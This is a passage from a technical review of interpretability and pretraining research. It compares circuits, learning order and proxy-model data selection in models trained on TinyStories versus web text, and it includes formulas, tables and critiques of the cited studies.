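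In the circuit for this task, induction heads and heads that respond to repeated tokens first detect that "John" has occurred twice. A second group of heads uses this information to direct attention away from "John". Name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy the name into the prediction, while copy-suppression heads lower the probability of "John".

Tigges and colleagues worked out this circuit in Pythia-160M and then tested for the same steps in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. For each step, they compared the effect of removing the expected heads with that of removing everything that could influence the step. The expected heads generally accounted for more than 50% of the effect, and for more than 70% in the last step. The circuits differed in some ways between models. For example, the larger models' circuits have heads for repeated tokens, while the one in Pythia-160M does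 not.

The heads that carry out each step can change even within one training run. In Pythia-160M, one head began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, but the model could still do the task. A head in layer 5 that helped continue sequences such as "Thursday, Friday" lost this behaviour late in training, at the same time as a head in layer 11 gained more of it.

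Larger models generally had larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of parts in the circuit ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 across the four tasks. Tigges and colleagues chose simple tasks that small models can learn, although the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, never learned the task with John and Mary. They acknowledge that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of solutions.

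### Do different-looking circuits compute different things?

Circuits extracted from a story-trained and a web-trained model would almost certainly contain different sets of connections. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show why this would not be enough to conclude that the models compute differently. They used a copying task in which the input contains a sequence such as A B C D, then later A B C, and the model has to predict D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands in the training data, plus a mixed control, and extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models, or 75 in total.

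The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but the connections specific to one frequency band also helped on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuit's performance. Repeated extractions from the same band also gave different circuits, apparently because many sets of connections work equally well and each extraction finds one of them. The same tests did detect a real difference in small transformers that Bayat Makou and colleagues had trained to use two separate rules, so the failure to find one between frequency bands is probably not due to an insensitive method.

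Differences in circuit structure do sometimes accompany differences in behaviour. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, examined how the web-trained model Gemma-2-2B adds two numbers. Sun ranked connections by importance and found about five families of circuit, depending on how many digits each number had. Accuracy could change by more than 20 percentage points when the longer number came second instead of first, which would not happen if the model used one general method for addition. Comparing two models' circuits on a single type of prompt could therefore miss important differences.

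The number of heads in a circuit also varies with a model's design. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared Pythia with Qwen2.5, another family of web-trained models, by removing heads one at a time until the model lost 80% of its performance:

| Model | Heads removed, John-and-Mary task | Heads removed, induction test |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | no measurable circuit |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 |
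| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 |

Venkatesh attributes the contrast to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share some of their weights, so removing one shared part disrupts them all. Most leading commercial models use this design or a similar one, whereas Pythia gives each head its own weights. The explanation is plausible but not established, because the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe.

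The results also depend on how induction is measured. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) attributes 94% of the induction effect in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model to three heads, compared with the 22 in Venkatesh's slightly larger model. But Xu's test was so hard that the model scored only about 4% before any heads were removed. In Pythia-160M, Venkatesh found no working induction circuit, but Xu reports one, and Tigges and colleagues found induction heads in its circuit for the John and Mary task. Failing one induction test is therefore weak evidence that a small model has no induction heads.

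### Why the structure of the text might matter

Since the Pythia models all learned from the same text, they cannot show whether a different corpus would produce different circuits. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, approached this question by training models on artificial text with and without hidden structure. They looked for three things:

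- **Induction heads**, which they measured by the attention from a repeated token to the token that had followed its earlier occurrence.
- **Function vectors**, which are compact internal representations of a task. After a list of words and their opposites, for example, a model's activity may represent "give the opposite". Adding that activity to the model as it reads a new word can make it produce that word's opposite.
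- **Self-repair**, also known as the Hydra effect, in which later parts of a model compensate when an earlier part is removed.

Their explanation is that natural text has hidden structure at more than one level. A story might have an overall plan, such as a sad ending, and each scene has its own more local content. The next word depends on both. A good predictor therefore has to work out the plan from separate parts of the text. If $z$ is a possible plan and $x_1,\dots,x_m$ are passages that are independent once the plan is known, then

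$$\log p(z \mid x_1,\dots,x_m) = \log p(z) + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(x_i \mid z) - \log p(x_1,\dots,x_m).$$

Each passage adds its own term to the sum. Suppose happy and sad endings are equally likely, one passage is three times as likely in a sad story as in a happy one, and another is twice as likely. Together they make a sad ending six times as likely as a happy one, a probability of 86%. A model that lost the part that processes the second passage would still give the sad ending a probability of 75%.

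According to this account, induction heads retrieve evidence from earlier in the text, function vectors represent the model's estimate of the plan, and self-repair is possible because several parts estimate the same thing. The proofs support some of these links better than others. They show that a good predictor must combine evidence from separate passages, but not that it must do so by matching repeated tokens. The self-repair proof assumes that a part's contribution averages about zero once the rest of the model's activity is known, and that returns diminish. Under these assumptions, removing the part does not lower the model's average support for the correct token. But a part that supplied new evidence, such as that in the second passage of the example, would not meet the first assumption.

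### Testing hierarchical and flat text

Rohweder and colleagues first tested their account on sequences of 128 tokens, divided into 16 segments. Each segment had six tokens of evidence, a marker and an answer. In the hierarchical version, the answer depended on two hidden states, one for the whole sequence, with a weight of 80%, and one for the segment. The flat version had the same segments and overall token frequencies, but the answer depended only on the segment, so evidence from other segments was useless.

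They trained ten pairs of six-layer transformers, with one model in each pair trained on each version. Induction heads, function vectors and self-repair between individual heads were all much stronger in the models trained on hierarchical text, and close to zero in the others. The average gap within pairs was 1.8 to 4.5 times its standard deviation. The difference was weaker for self-repair after removing a whole layer, and was not significant after correcting for multiple tests.

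The second, larger experiment used models with 17 million parameters and 16 layers, each trained on 10 billion tokens. For the flat corpus, a program chose each token using only the few tokens before it. For the hierarchical corpus, a grammar generated documents made of sections, paragraphs and sentences, and each document had its own ranking of common and rare words. The comparison model was OLMo-1B, which has about a billion parameters and was trained on natural text.

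| | Flat n-gram text | Grammar-generated text | Natural text (OLMo-1B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | no | yes | yes |
| Function vectors | no | yes | not measured |
| Self-repair | no | yes, stronger than in OLMo-1B | yes |

The induction score of the model trained on grammar-generated text followed a course similar to OLMo-1B's, and function vectors strengthened at about the same time. The model also learned the grammar's structure. A simple probe of its middle-layer activity recovered about 90% of the links between words in the sentences' grammatical trees.

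The two small models had the same design, so this is good evidence that the training text helps determine which circuits form. Rohweder and colleagues left function vectors out of the OLMo-1B measurements to save computing power, so the match with natural text covers only two of the three phenomena. For self-repair, they used the whole-layer measure, which gave the weaker result in the first experiment.

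It is less clear that hierarchy itself is responsible. In both experiments, the flat text also lacked any useful connection between distant passages. Each grammar-generated document uses certain words more often than other documents do, so a word that has already appeared several times is likely to appear again. This alone would reward a model for using earlier text. A useful control would be a corpus in which each document has its own set of frequent words but no sections, paragraphs or grammar. If induction heads formed on that corpus too, long-range repetition would be a better explanation than hierarchy.

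### Does TinyStories have enough hierarchy?

The theory requires only two levels of hidden structure, and TinyStories almost certainly has them. The prompts often asked for a bad ending or a moral, so many stories began with something like an overall plan. Within a story, the next word depends on the current scene and on who is speaking. Names and objects recur, so separate passages provide evidence about the same characters and events. In these respects, TinyStories is much closer to the hierarchical corpus than to the flat one, so story-trained models with enough layers should develop at least some of the same circuits.

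Induction circuits may be weaker or less general in models trained on synthetic stories than in web-trained models. Induction is most useful for sequences that repeat within a text but are hard to predict from training data alone, such as surnames, variable names in code or the titles of cited works. Stories for toddlers contain few of these. They are also short and have no chapters or sections, so there are fewer levels of structure to track. Stock phrases further reduce the need for induction, since a model can learn during training that "upon" follows "once" and doesn't need an earlier example in the story.

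Rohweder and colleagues did not train a model on stories, but a variation on their experiment could test this. It would train one model on TinyStories and another on a copy with sentences randomly swapped between stories. Each sentence would be unchanged, but a name or plan at the start of a story would no longer help to predict the rest. If induction heads formed only in the model trained on intact stories, story-level structure would be the likely cause. If they formed in both models, repetition within sentences would be enough for them to form.

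### Similar loss curves do not show similar circuits

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) used story-trained models to support a claim about circuits. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, they asked whether models process different languages with shared features. They trained 12-layer models on web text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the data. As a small-scale check, they trained four-layer models on TinyStories translated into the same languages.

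Their main tool, the cross-layer transcoder, resembles a sparse autoencoder. It turns the input to a layer's feed-forward network into a small number of active features, and uses them to predict the output of that network and of those in later layers. Researchers can then trace how features in one layer influence features in the next and, eventually, the predicted token. For each feature, Harrasse and colleagues calculated how evenly its activity is spread across the five languages:

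$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \ln p_l,$$

where $p_l$ is the share of the passages activating the feature that are in language $l$. A feature active in only one language scores 0, one split equally between two languages scores 0.43, and one active equally in all five scores 1.

In the 12-layer models, the scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the end. This suggests that the models convert each language into partly shared representations and then back into a particular language. The pattern also appeared in Llama-3.2-1B and in a 12-layer model trained without English.

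An appendix reports that the story-trained models' loss fell to good levels in all five languages, and concludes from this that the organisation of multilingual circuits is stable across scales. This does not follow, because a model with five separate sets of circuits could have the same loss as one with a single shared set.

Other results in the same paper count against the inference. When Harrasse and colleagues measured the features of a story-trained model directly, they found similar scores in all four layers instead of the rise and fall. A model trained on 90% English had a competitive loss on Arabic but could not complete the Arabic version of "The opposite of 'men' is". In Arabic, it lacked a group of features for men and women that was present in most of the other languages, and artificially adding their activity produced the right answer. Similarly, Rohweder and colleagues describe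 the loss curves of their three models as comparable, yet the model trained on flat text had none of the circuits they were looking for.

Harrasse and colleagues attribute the missing pattern to depth, arguing that four layers may be too few for separate early, middle and late stages. This is reasonable, but the story-trained models also learned from narrower text and less of it, about 1.4 billion tokens compared with 3.6 billion for the other models. Training a 12-layer model on the translated stories would help separate these explanations.

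### Circuits measured inside story-trained models

Few studies have directly measured named circuits in story-trained models. The closest work is by Xu, who trained an eight-layer model with 51 million parameters on TinyStories six times, each with a different random seed. During training, Xu periodically inserted a memory task in which the model had to recall a secret code given earlier in a passage, with other text in between.

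Xu first looked for heads whose output varies a lot with the input. Collecting a head's output over many passages and breaking it into independent directions gives each direction a share $p_i$ of the total variation. The effective number of directions is then

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

A head whose output is nearly the same every time scores about 1, and one whose output varies equally in four directions scores 4. In one of the six models, four of the 128 heads stood out at about the time the model learned the task. They attended strongly to the position of the code, and removing them reduced accuracy from about 96% to about 20%. Removing four other heads from the same layer made no difference.

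All six models learned the task, but each used different heads. If models with the same design and training text can use different heads, a difference in heads between a story-trained and a web-trained model is not evidence that the corpus had an effect.

The memory circuit is probably not an induction circuit. The four heads in the model described above are all in the first layer, where heads have access only to the tokens and their positions. An induction head normally also needs information that a previous-token head adds in an earlier layer. The four heads may instead recognise the codewords themselves, which all came from a fixed list of 512. The circuit also formed in response to an inserted task, so it is not evidence of what training on stories alone would produce. Xu reports induction circuits of three to six heads in web-trained models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, but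 did not run the induction test on the story-trained models, judging them too small for the test to be informative.

A fair test would use a story-trained model with at least two layers and no inserted task. The test text would put familiar words in unusual pairs, such as a story that mentions a "purple spoon" and later reaches the word "purple" again. Random tokens would work less well, because the model has never seen anything like them and might fail for that reason alone. The researcher could find the heads that attend to the earlier "spoon", remove them, and check whether the model becomes less likely to predict "spoon" after the second "purple". Running the same test on a tiny web-trained model of the same design would show whether the training text makes a difference.

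## Do the two kinds of model learn in the same order?

Most evidence about the order in which language models learn skills comes from web-trained models. Studies of story-trained models report learning curves and final losses, but no published study appears to have tracked the same skills as they develop in both kinds of model. The best-documented event in training is the sudden appearance of induction heads, the attention heads that continue a repeated sequence.

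### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much each one gained from context, calculated as the loss on the 50th token of a passage minus the loss on the 500th. The gain was below 0.15 nats at first, rose to about 0.4 nats between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. At 0.4 nats, a model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The final gain was about the same in models of very different sizes, but one-layer models never showed this rise.

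Induction heads formed in the same window, where the loss curve has a small bump, and predictions changed accordingly. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared, but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

Two experiments suggest that induction heads cause the gain. In the first, Olsson and colleagues changed the attention mechanism so that a head could match on both the token at each position and the one before it, which makes induction possible in a single layer. One-layer models then showed the gain, and deeper models showed it earlier. In the second, they removed heads from trained models and found that almost all of the gain in small models with no feed-forward layers came from induction heads. For large models, their only evidence was that the heads and the gain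 appeared at about the same time, based on about 15 snapshots of each model. They acknowledge that some other change, such as learning to combine layers, could have produced both.

A later paper, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, confirmed the early jump but found that it is only part of how models learn from context. In all seven Pythia models it examined, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000. Heads that produce function vectors, which are compact representations of a task, appeared at around step 16,000 and strengthened until the end of training. The models began to get better at picking up a task from a few examples when the induction heads appeared, but kept improving long afterwards.

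### Predicting when induction heads appear

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is not a constant. They trained GPT-2-type models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on web text and added six published Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion, for a total of 35 runs. A model updates its parameters after each batch of $B$ passages, each $C$ tokens long. The number of updates before induction heads start to form is approximately

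$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}.$$

Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates before the heads form by 23%, and doubling the context length reduces it by 35%. Each update then covers twice as many tokens, so the heads form later when measured in tokens. The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. Model size had no detectable effect.

When Aoyama and colleagues selected passages with more repeated word pairs, the heads strengthened faster, but the point at which they started to form did not change significantly. With too little repetition, the heads did not form at all. They also failed to form when the context was 16 tokens or shorter, because more than 95% of passages that short contain no repeated pair.

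To find out how much repetition is enough, the study generated artificial text with two adjustable properties. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the passage. Reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. In "Tom ran home and Tom ran away", two of the seven words are repeats, so the frequency is 0.29. The second "Tom" is followed by "ran" again, but the second "ran" is not followed by "home", so the reliability is 0.5. Induction heads formed when reliability was above roughly

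$$0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

This boundary does not apply directly to natural text. In 64-token passages from the study's web corpus, the frequency is 0.17 and the reliability is 0.07. At that frequency, the formula would require a reliability of about 0.30, yet models trained on such passages did form induction heads. Every word in the artificial text had the same chance of repeating, whereas in natural text a few names and topic words probably account for most of the useful repetition.

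*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, a 2025 mathematical study by Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, appears to reach the opposite conclusion about context length. It analyses a simplified two-layer transformer that is given $N$ pairs of items and labels and must then output the label of one item. The study proves that the time until an induction head forms grows as $N^2$, so doubling the number of pairs makes this take about four times as long.

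They also proved that the parts of the circuit always form in the same order. Before training, the attention heads average over everything in the context. This average contains a faint trace of the right label, about $1/N$ in strength, so the model first learns to output what its heads retrieve. The second layer then learns to look for the label that belongs to the item in question. Finally, the first layer learns to link each label to the item before it, although this step comes first in the computation. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that only three quantities can change during training, and that the question is always about the last pair.

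The two results conflict because a longer context has several effects. In the simplified task, it only adds wrong answers to choose from. In ordinary text, it also puts more tokens into each update and more repeated pairs into each passage, and these benefits seem to outweigh the extra difficulty. Aoyama and colleagues saw signs that the difficulty may outweigh the benefits at very long contexts, but they did not establish the cause.

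### Timing on short, repetitive stories

Neither study trained a model on TinyStories, so what follows is inference. The first formula gives these estimates, with a plausible batch size for a small story run:

| Run | Batch size | Context length | Updates | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1,024 | 2,048 | about 390 | about 820 million |
| Story-trained model | 64 | 512 | about 2,600 | about 84 million |
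| Story-trained model, shorter context | 64 | 256 | about 4,000 | about 65 million |

TinyStories has about 467 million tokens, so induction heads would start to form 14 to 18% of the way through the first pass, compared with less than 0.3% of the way through training in Pythia. They could therefore form after far fewer tokens in a TinyStories model but much later as a share of the run. Two models compared at the halfway point of training would be at very different stages.

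These estimates could be wrong because the formula leaves out the learning rate and describes models with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, whereas Eldan and Li used 10,000. The stories also differ from web text in ways that could offset each other. Names and objects recur within a few sentences, which Muşat and colleagues suggest would work like a shorter context and speed up learning. But many of the repeated pairs are stock phrases, which do little to make a model develop induction heads.

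The usual measure of the jump, which compares the 50th and 500th tokens in a context, would also need to change. An average story is about 220 tokens long, so those two tokens usually belong to different stories, and a gain between them would partly reflect how much one story helps to predict another. Comparing the 20th and 150th tokens of a single story would avoid this.

### Loss, size and compute in story-trained models

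Eldan and Li trained models with 2 to 12 layers and widths from 64 to 2,048, and recorded which one reached the lowest loss for each computing budget. They did not publish a fitted exponent for how the best model size grows with compute, so readers can't compare it with the 0.7 and 0.5 found for larger models. With 100 times as much compute, an exponent of 0.5 means a model 10 times as large, trained for 10 times as many steps, while 0.7 means a model 25 times as large, trained for only 4 times as many. The TinyStories paper also describes the exponent as greater than 1, which is probably a slip, since it contradicts both values and would mean that the best number of training steps falls as the budget grows.

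The paper's results do allow a comparison of width and depth. The number of parameters in a transformer's layers is roughly 12 times the number of layers times the square of the width. A model with eight layers therefore has about as many layer parameters as one with two layers and twice the width:

| Layer parameters | Eight layers: width, loss, consistency | Two layers: width, loss, consistency |
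|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 64, 2.08, 4.45 | 128, **1.92**, **4.75** |
| 1.6 million | 128, 1.65, 7.10 | 256, **1.60**, **7.20** |
| 6.3 million | 256, **1.38**, **8.02** | 512, 1.39, 7.90 |
| 25 million | 512, **1.20**, **8.95** | 1,024, 1.27, 8.52 |

The wider, shallower model does better at the two smallest sizes, and the deeper one does better at the largest. This reversal within TinyStories is a reason not to extrapolate findings about width and depth to a model a thousand times larger. The wide models' advantage may come partly from their embeddings, which double in size when the width doubles but are not included in the table's parameter counts.

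In Eldan and Li's tests, knowledge of simple facts depended more on width, while tracking characters and following instructions depended more on depth. At width 768, going from one layer to two raised the score for following instructions from 5.81 to 7.97, but the grammar score only from 7.35 to 8.01. Induction heads need two layers, so they may contribute to this jump, although Eldan and Li did not look for them. They also did not train matching models on web text, so these trade-offs are untested there.

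Losses level off at about 1.18 in the largest models, and at width 1,024 the 12-layer model does slightly worse than the 8-layer one (1.22 against 1.20). All the models in this comparison trained for the same number of steps, so the largest may have needed more training. A scaling law fitted to these numbers would combine the effects of size and of stopping early.

### Similar stages at different times

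Web-trained models of different sizes and families learn skills in broadly the same order, though the position of individual skills varies. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tested models on a set of simple tasks throughout pre-training and ranked the tasks by when each skill emerged. The rank correlation between two models, which is 1 if their orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated, averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93.

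Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, compared six Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They asked which texts move a model towards the parameters it ends up with. If $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters before an update and $\theta^*$ for the final ones, the contribution of the update is

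$$\lVert \theta^* - \theta_t \rVert^2 - \lVert \theta^* - \theta_{t+1} \rVert^2,$$

which is positive if the update brings the model closer to its final state. They then estimated how much each text in the batch contributed. Literary texts contributed relatively more early in training, and texts on science and computing relatively more later. The pattern was broadly similar at all six sizes, but several transitions that larger models made in the middle of training came later in smaller ones.

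Distance between parameters is an indirect measure of learning, since a large change in parameters may barely affect what a model predicts. A second measure, based on how much each text helps with predictions in a chosen subject, did not consistently show the shift from literature to science. The estimates are also least accurate early in training, when their correlation with exact values was about 0.6, compared with 0.95 later. Nishida and colleagues tested only closely related models trained on very similar data.

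Model size therefore seems to affect the timing of later stages more than that of the first. It had no detectable effect on when induction heads form, a few hundred updates into training, but it shifted transitions that come tens of thousands of updates later. A plausible reason is that induction is simple enough to fit in even a small model, whereas later skills compete for limited capacity.

The order of the training text also affects the timing of learning more than its sequence. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters on the same 300 billion tokens in different orders. One order was random, and the others sorted passages by word frequency, by the age at which people learn the words, or by the variety of verbs. They trained the largest model on only two of these orders. They then used 14 statistics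 of the models' weights to divide training into phases. The models went through the same sequence of phases in every case, but spent different amounts of time in each. But all the models eventually saw the same passages, so this does not show that a model trained only on stories would go through the same phases.

The evidence from story-trained models fits the broad pattern. In Eldan and Li's runs, grammar levelled off before consistency and creativity. Earlier work summarised by Nishida and colleagues found that Pythia models acquire basic linguistic abilities between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and make most of their gains on other benchmarks between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The match is loose, partly because the grammar score has less room to rise, so it would level off early even if the underlying skill were still improving. The best story-trained model scored 8.62 for grammar, close to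 GPT-4's 8.75, but the highest creativity score was only 7.13, against GPT-4's 8.21.

The amount of context models can use gives more precise evidence of a shared order. Cagnetta and colleagues trained separate models on increasing amounts of text and measured the loss at each context length. On both TinyStories and Wikipedia articles, models learned to use short contexts first, in line with Nguyen's finding that short n-gram rules give way to longer ones. Their formula implies that doubling the usable context takes about 3.4 times as much text for TinyStories and 3.7 times as much for Wikipedia, so the pace differs only slightly.

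### What is different about tiny runs

Story-trained models usually see their corpus several times, with four passes in Nguyen's main run and ten in Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick's experiments. Later passes cannot affect what a model learns during the first, which probably includes induction heads. They mainly give slower skills more time to develop. For example, the coherence of the models trained on children's stories kept improving after the first pass. But later passes can also add a final stage of memorisation, as in Nguyen's ten-pass run. A web-scale model that sees most of its text once or a few times may never reach that stage.

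Tiny models can also train on far more text for their size. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick's models trained on between 300 and 38,000 tokens per parameter, excluding embeddings, while DeepSeek-V4 trained on about 21 per parameter, or 670 per active parameter. Very long training can strain a small model's output layer, whose width limits how many patterns of next-token probabilities it can produce. Elgaar and Amiri found signs of this strain late in training on randomly ordered text in models with up to 160 million parameters, and much weaker signs at 410 million. Like extra passes, a high ratio of tokens to parameters could add a late decline without rearranging the earlier stages. Story-trained models may be less prone to this decline because simple stories require fewer patterns, but Elgaar and Amiri didn't test this, as they trained only on broad text. A small model may also never reach the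 later stages, however long it trains.

The shortage of rare words is more likely to change the order itself. A model can store what usually follows a common word, but for a word it has hardly seen, it has to rely on the context. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) includes a task that uses only rare tokens, and a model can solve it only with an induction circuit. In Aoyama and colleagues' artificial text, when there was barely enough repetition, induction heads formed only if a few words were very common and most were rare, as in natural language, and if the words also fell into categories.

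TinyStories has few words that are rare in this sense. The prompts required each listed word in roughly 4,000 stories, enough for a model to learn how the word is used. Looking back still helps a model predict characters' names, since only the story itself shows whether it is about Tom or Lily. A story-trained model may therefore develop induction heads, but after it has learned much of the grammar and many of the stock phrases. In web-trained models, by contrast, induction heads form before most other measured skills.

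## Is the gap caused by model size or by narrow data?

Story-trained models have less reliable grammar and know fewer facts than web-scale models, which could be due to their small size or their narrow training text. No published study appears to have run the full experiment needed to separate these causes, but several have varied one while holding the other fixed, in models of up to about a billion parameters.

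### Changing the size and keeping the web data

Developers can't afford to train a large model on every candidate corpus, so they often train small proxy models to help predict which corpus will work best for the large one. Studies of proxy models therefore show how much model size alone changes the effect of the training text.

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained models of several sizes on ten training sets. Six were existing collections, such as books, Wikipedia and scientific papers. Algorithms selected the other four from web text, and one of these was meant to make the model worse. The largest model had 760 million parameters. The main small model used as a proxy for it had 57 million and trained on fewer tokens, so it used about 1/175 of the compute. On each of six test sets, they checked whether the training sets that gave the small model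 a low loss did the same for the large model.

The losses of the small and large models were generally highly correlated across the training sets. The correlation was weaker on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA, especially for the smallest proxies, which had about 40 million parameters and used 370 times less compute than the large model. An appendix describes the small model in the main comparison differently, as having 82 million parameters and using 85 times less compute, so the exact difference in scale is uncertain.

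A proxy can be useful even if it fails a benchmark. On HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most sensible continuation of a passage, small proxies did no better than guessing, but their losses still followed those of the large model. Suppose better training data raises the probability of the right answer from 0.05 to 0.15 while a wrong answer stays at 0.40. The model still chooses the wrong answer, so its accuracy stays the same, but its loss on the right answer falls from 3.0 to 1.9 nats.

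Books and code are easy to rank as training sets because they are so different, but finer choices need larger proxies. When Khaddaj and colleagues used proxies to pick individual training examples for the 760-million-parameter model, the benefit began to shrink once the proxy's compute fell to a quarter of the large model's.

Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, compared corpora that were much more alike. They trained 1,050 models on 25 web corpora, many of them variants of one another, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and with three random seeds. They then counted how often the better of two corpora at a small size was also better at 1 billion parameters. The ranking at 150 million parameters was correct for about 80% of the 300 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Extrapolating a scaling law fitted to several small sizes did not give better decisions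 for the same compute.

The smallest usable proxy depends on the test. Very small models were enough to rank the corpora on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only useful predictions came from partly trained versions of the 1-billion-parameter models. Magnusson and colleagues improved the small models' predictions by measuring the probability of the right answer instead of counting right answers. For several benchmarks, this method ranked more than 80% of pairs of corpora correctly with 0.01% of the large model's compute.

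Later studies extract still more information from each small model. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) ranks corpora for a 1.2-billion-parameter model using proxies with fewer than 100 million. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, have the proxy read solutions written by an expert, which can be a person or a stronger model. At each token $t$ they record a measure $m_t$, such as whether the expert's token was the proxy's first choice, and a weight $w_t$, such as how rare the token is. The score is the weighted average

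$$\frac{\sum_t w_t m_t}{\sum_t w_t}.$$

If a proxy model correctly predicts three common tokens, each with weight 0.2, and misses a rare one with weight 0.9, it gets 75% of the tokens right but has a weighted score of only $0.6/1.5 = 0.40$. With measures like this, proxies of 4 to 90 million parameters ranked the 25 DataDecide corpora as accurately as ordinary benchmark scores did, using about 10,000 times less compute.

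These proxies are about as small as story-trained models, yet they give useful information about a model with a billion parameters. A small model can therefore still be useful for comparing training data. But none of these studies included a corpus of simple stories, and the largest target models are still far from web scale.

Patel and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with loss, the usual measure in work on story-trained models. They ranked 18 reasoning models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, by their loss on web text. The rank correlation between loss and scores on hard reasoning tests averaged only 0.36, compared with 0.81 for a combination of their own measures. The correlation with loss is probably weak partly because the models were trained further after pre-training, which can improve reasoning without improving predictions of web pages.

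### The learning rate can reverse a ranking

Training settings can also make a small experiment misleading. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that researchers usually train small proxy models with the same settings on every corpus, whereas developers tune a large model's settings to their chosen corpus. DataDecide used fixed settings for its large models too, so its 80% figure may not apply to tuned models.

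The paper compared 23 data recipes, which differed in their mix of sources, filtering and removal of duplicates. The proxy was a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters, and the target was a Pythia model with 1 billion, tuned separately for each recipe. When the proxy trained at a usual learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$, many recipes ranked differently at the two sizes. With a very small learning rate, the rank correlation rose above 0.95. The paper gives this rate as $10^{-5}$ in the text and $10^{-6}$ in a figure. With a 774-million-parameter target, three proxies from different model families had rank correlations below 0.75 at the usual rates and above 0.92 at small ones.

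The ranking of datasets can change even when model size doesn't. Wang and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of one web corpus, which differed in how strictly repeated text had been removed. Slightly raising the learning rate reversed which version ranked higher.

A single training step shows how this can happen. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the parameters move. If $\nabla \ell$ is the gradient of the loss on the training text, the step changes the parameters by $-\eta \nabla \ell$. The first two terms of a Taylor expansion give the change in loss on the test text:

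$$\Delta \approx -\eta a + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, b, \qquad a = \nabla \ell_{\text{test}} \cdot \nabla \ell, \qquad b = \nabla \ell^{\top} H\, \nabla \ell,$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the test loss. The value of $a$ is high if a change that helps on the training text also helps on the test text. The value of $b$ is high if the test loss curves steeply upwards along the step, so that a long step overshoots. Take two corpora with invented values:

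| Learning rate | Corpus A ($a = 1.0$, $b = 8$) | Corpus B ($a = 0.8$, $b = 2$) | Lower test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.0096 | −0.0079 | A |
| 0.1 | −0.060 | −0.070 | B |

At the small rate, $\eta^2$ is so small that only $a$ matters, and corpus A wins. At the larger rate, the curvature term costs corpus A more than its better alignment gains. The order reverses at

$$\eta = \frac{2(a_A - a_B)}{b_A - b_B} = \frac{2 \times 0.2}{6} \approx 0.067.$$

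Real training takes thousands of steps on noisy batches, so this calculation gives an intuition rather than a proof. Wang and colleagues prove a related result for a simplified network with fixed random features, in which only the output weights are trained. If the network is wide enough and the learning rate small enough, the ranking of two datasets is very probably the same as it would be for an infinitely wide network.

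At a very small learning rate, the method's ranking mostly reflects how closely the training text resembles the test text. This works for choosing between web corpora when the test text is also broad, but a corpus of children's stories would rank low because it doesn't resemble web text, whatever skills a model might eventually learn from it.

### Restricting web text to simple words

Other experiments keep the size fixed and change the text. In *Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models*, Muckatira, Deshpande and colleagues (2024) made a simplified corpus by filtering SlimPajama, a large collection of mostly web text, rather than by having a language model write it. They kept stretches in which at most 1.5% of the words fell outside a list of 21,036 words taken from speech to children. They trained models of 18 sizes, from about 1 to 165 million parameters, on 2.1 billion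 tokens of either simplified or ordinary text.

| Parameters | Trained on simplified text: perplexity on simplified text | Trained on ordinary text: perplexity on simplified text | Trained on ordinary text: perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 92.0 | 162.8 | 193.2 |
| 16 million | 32.7 | 53.6 | 49.2 |
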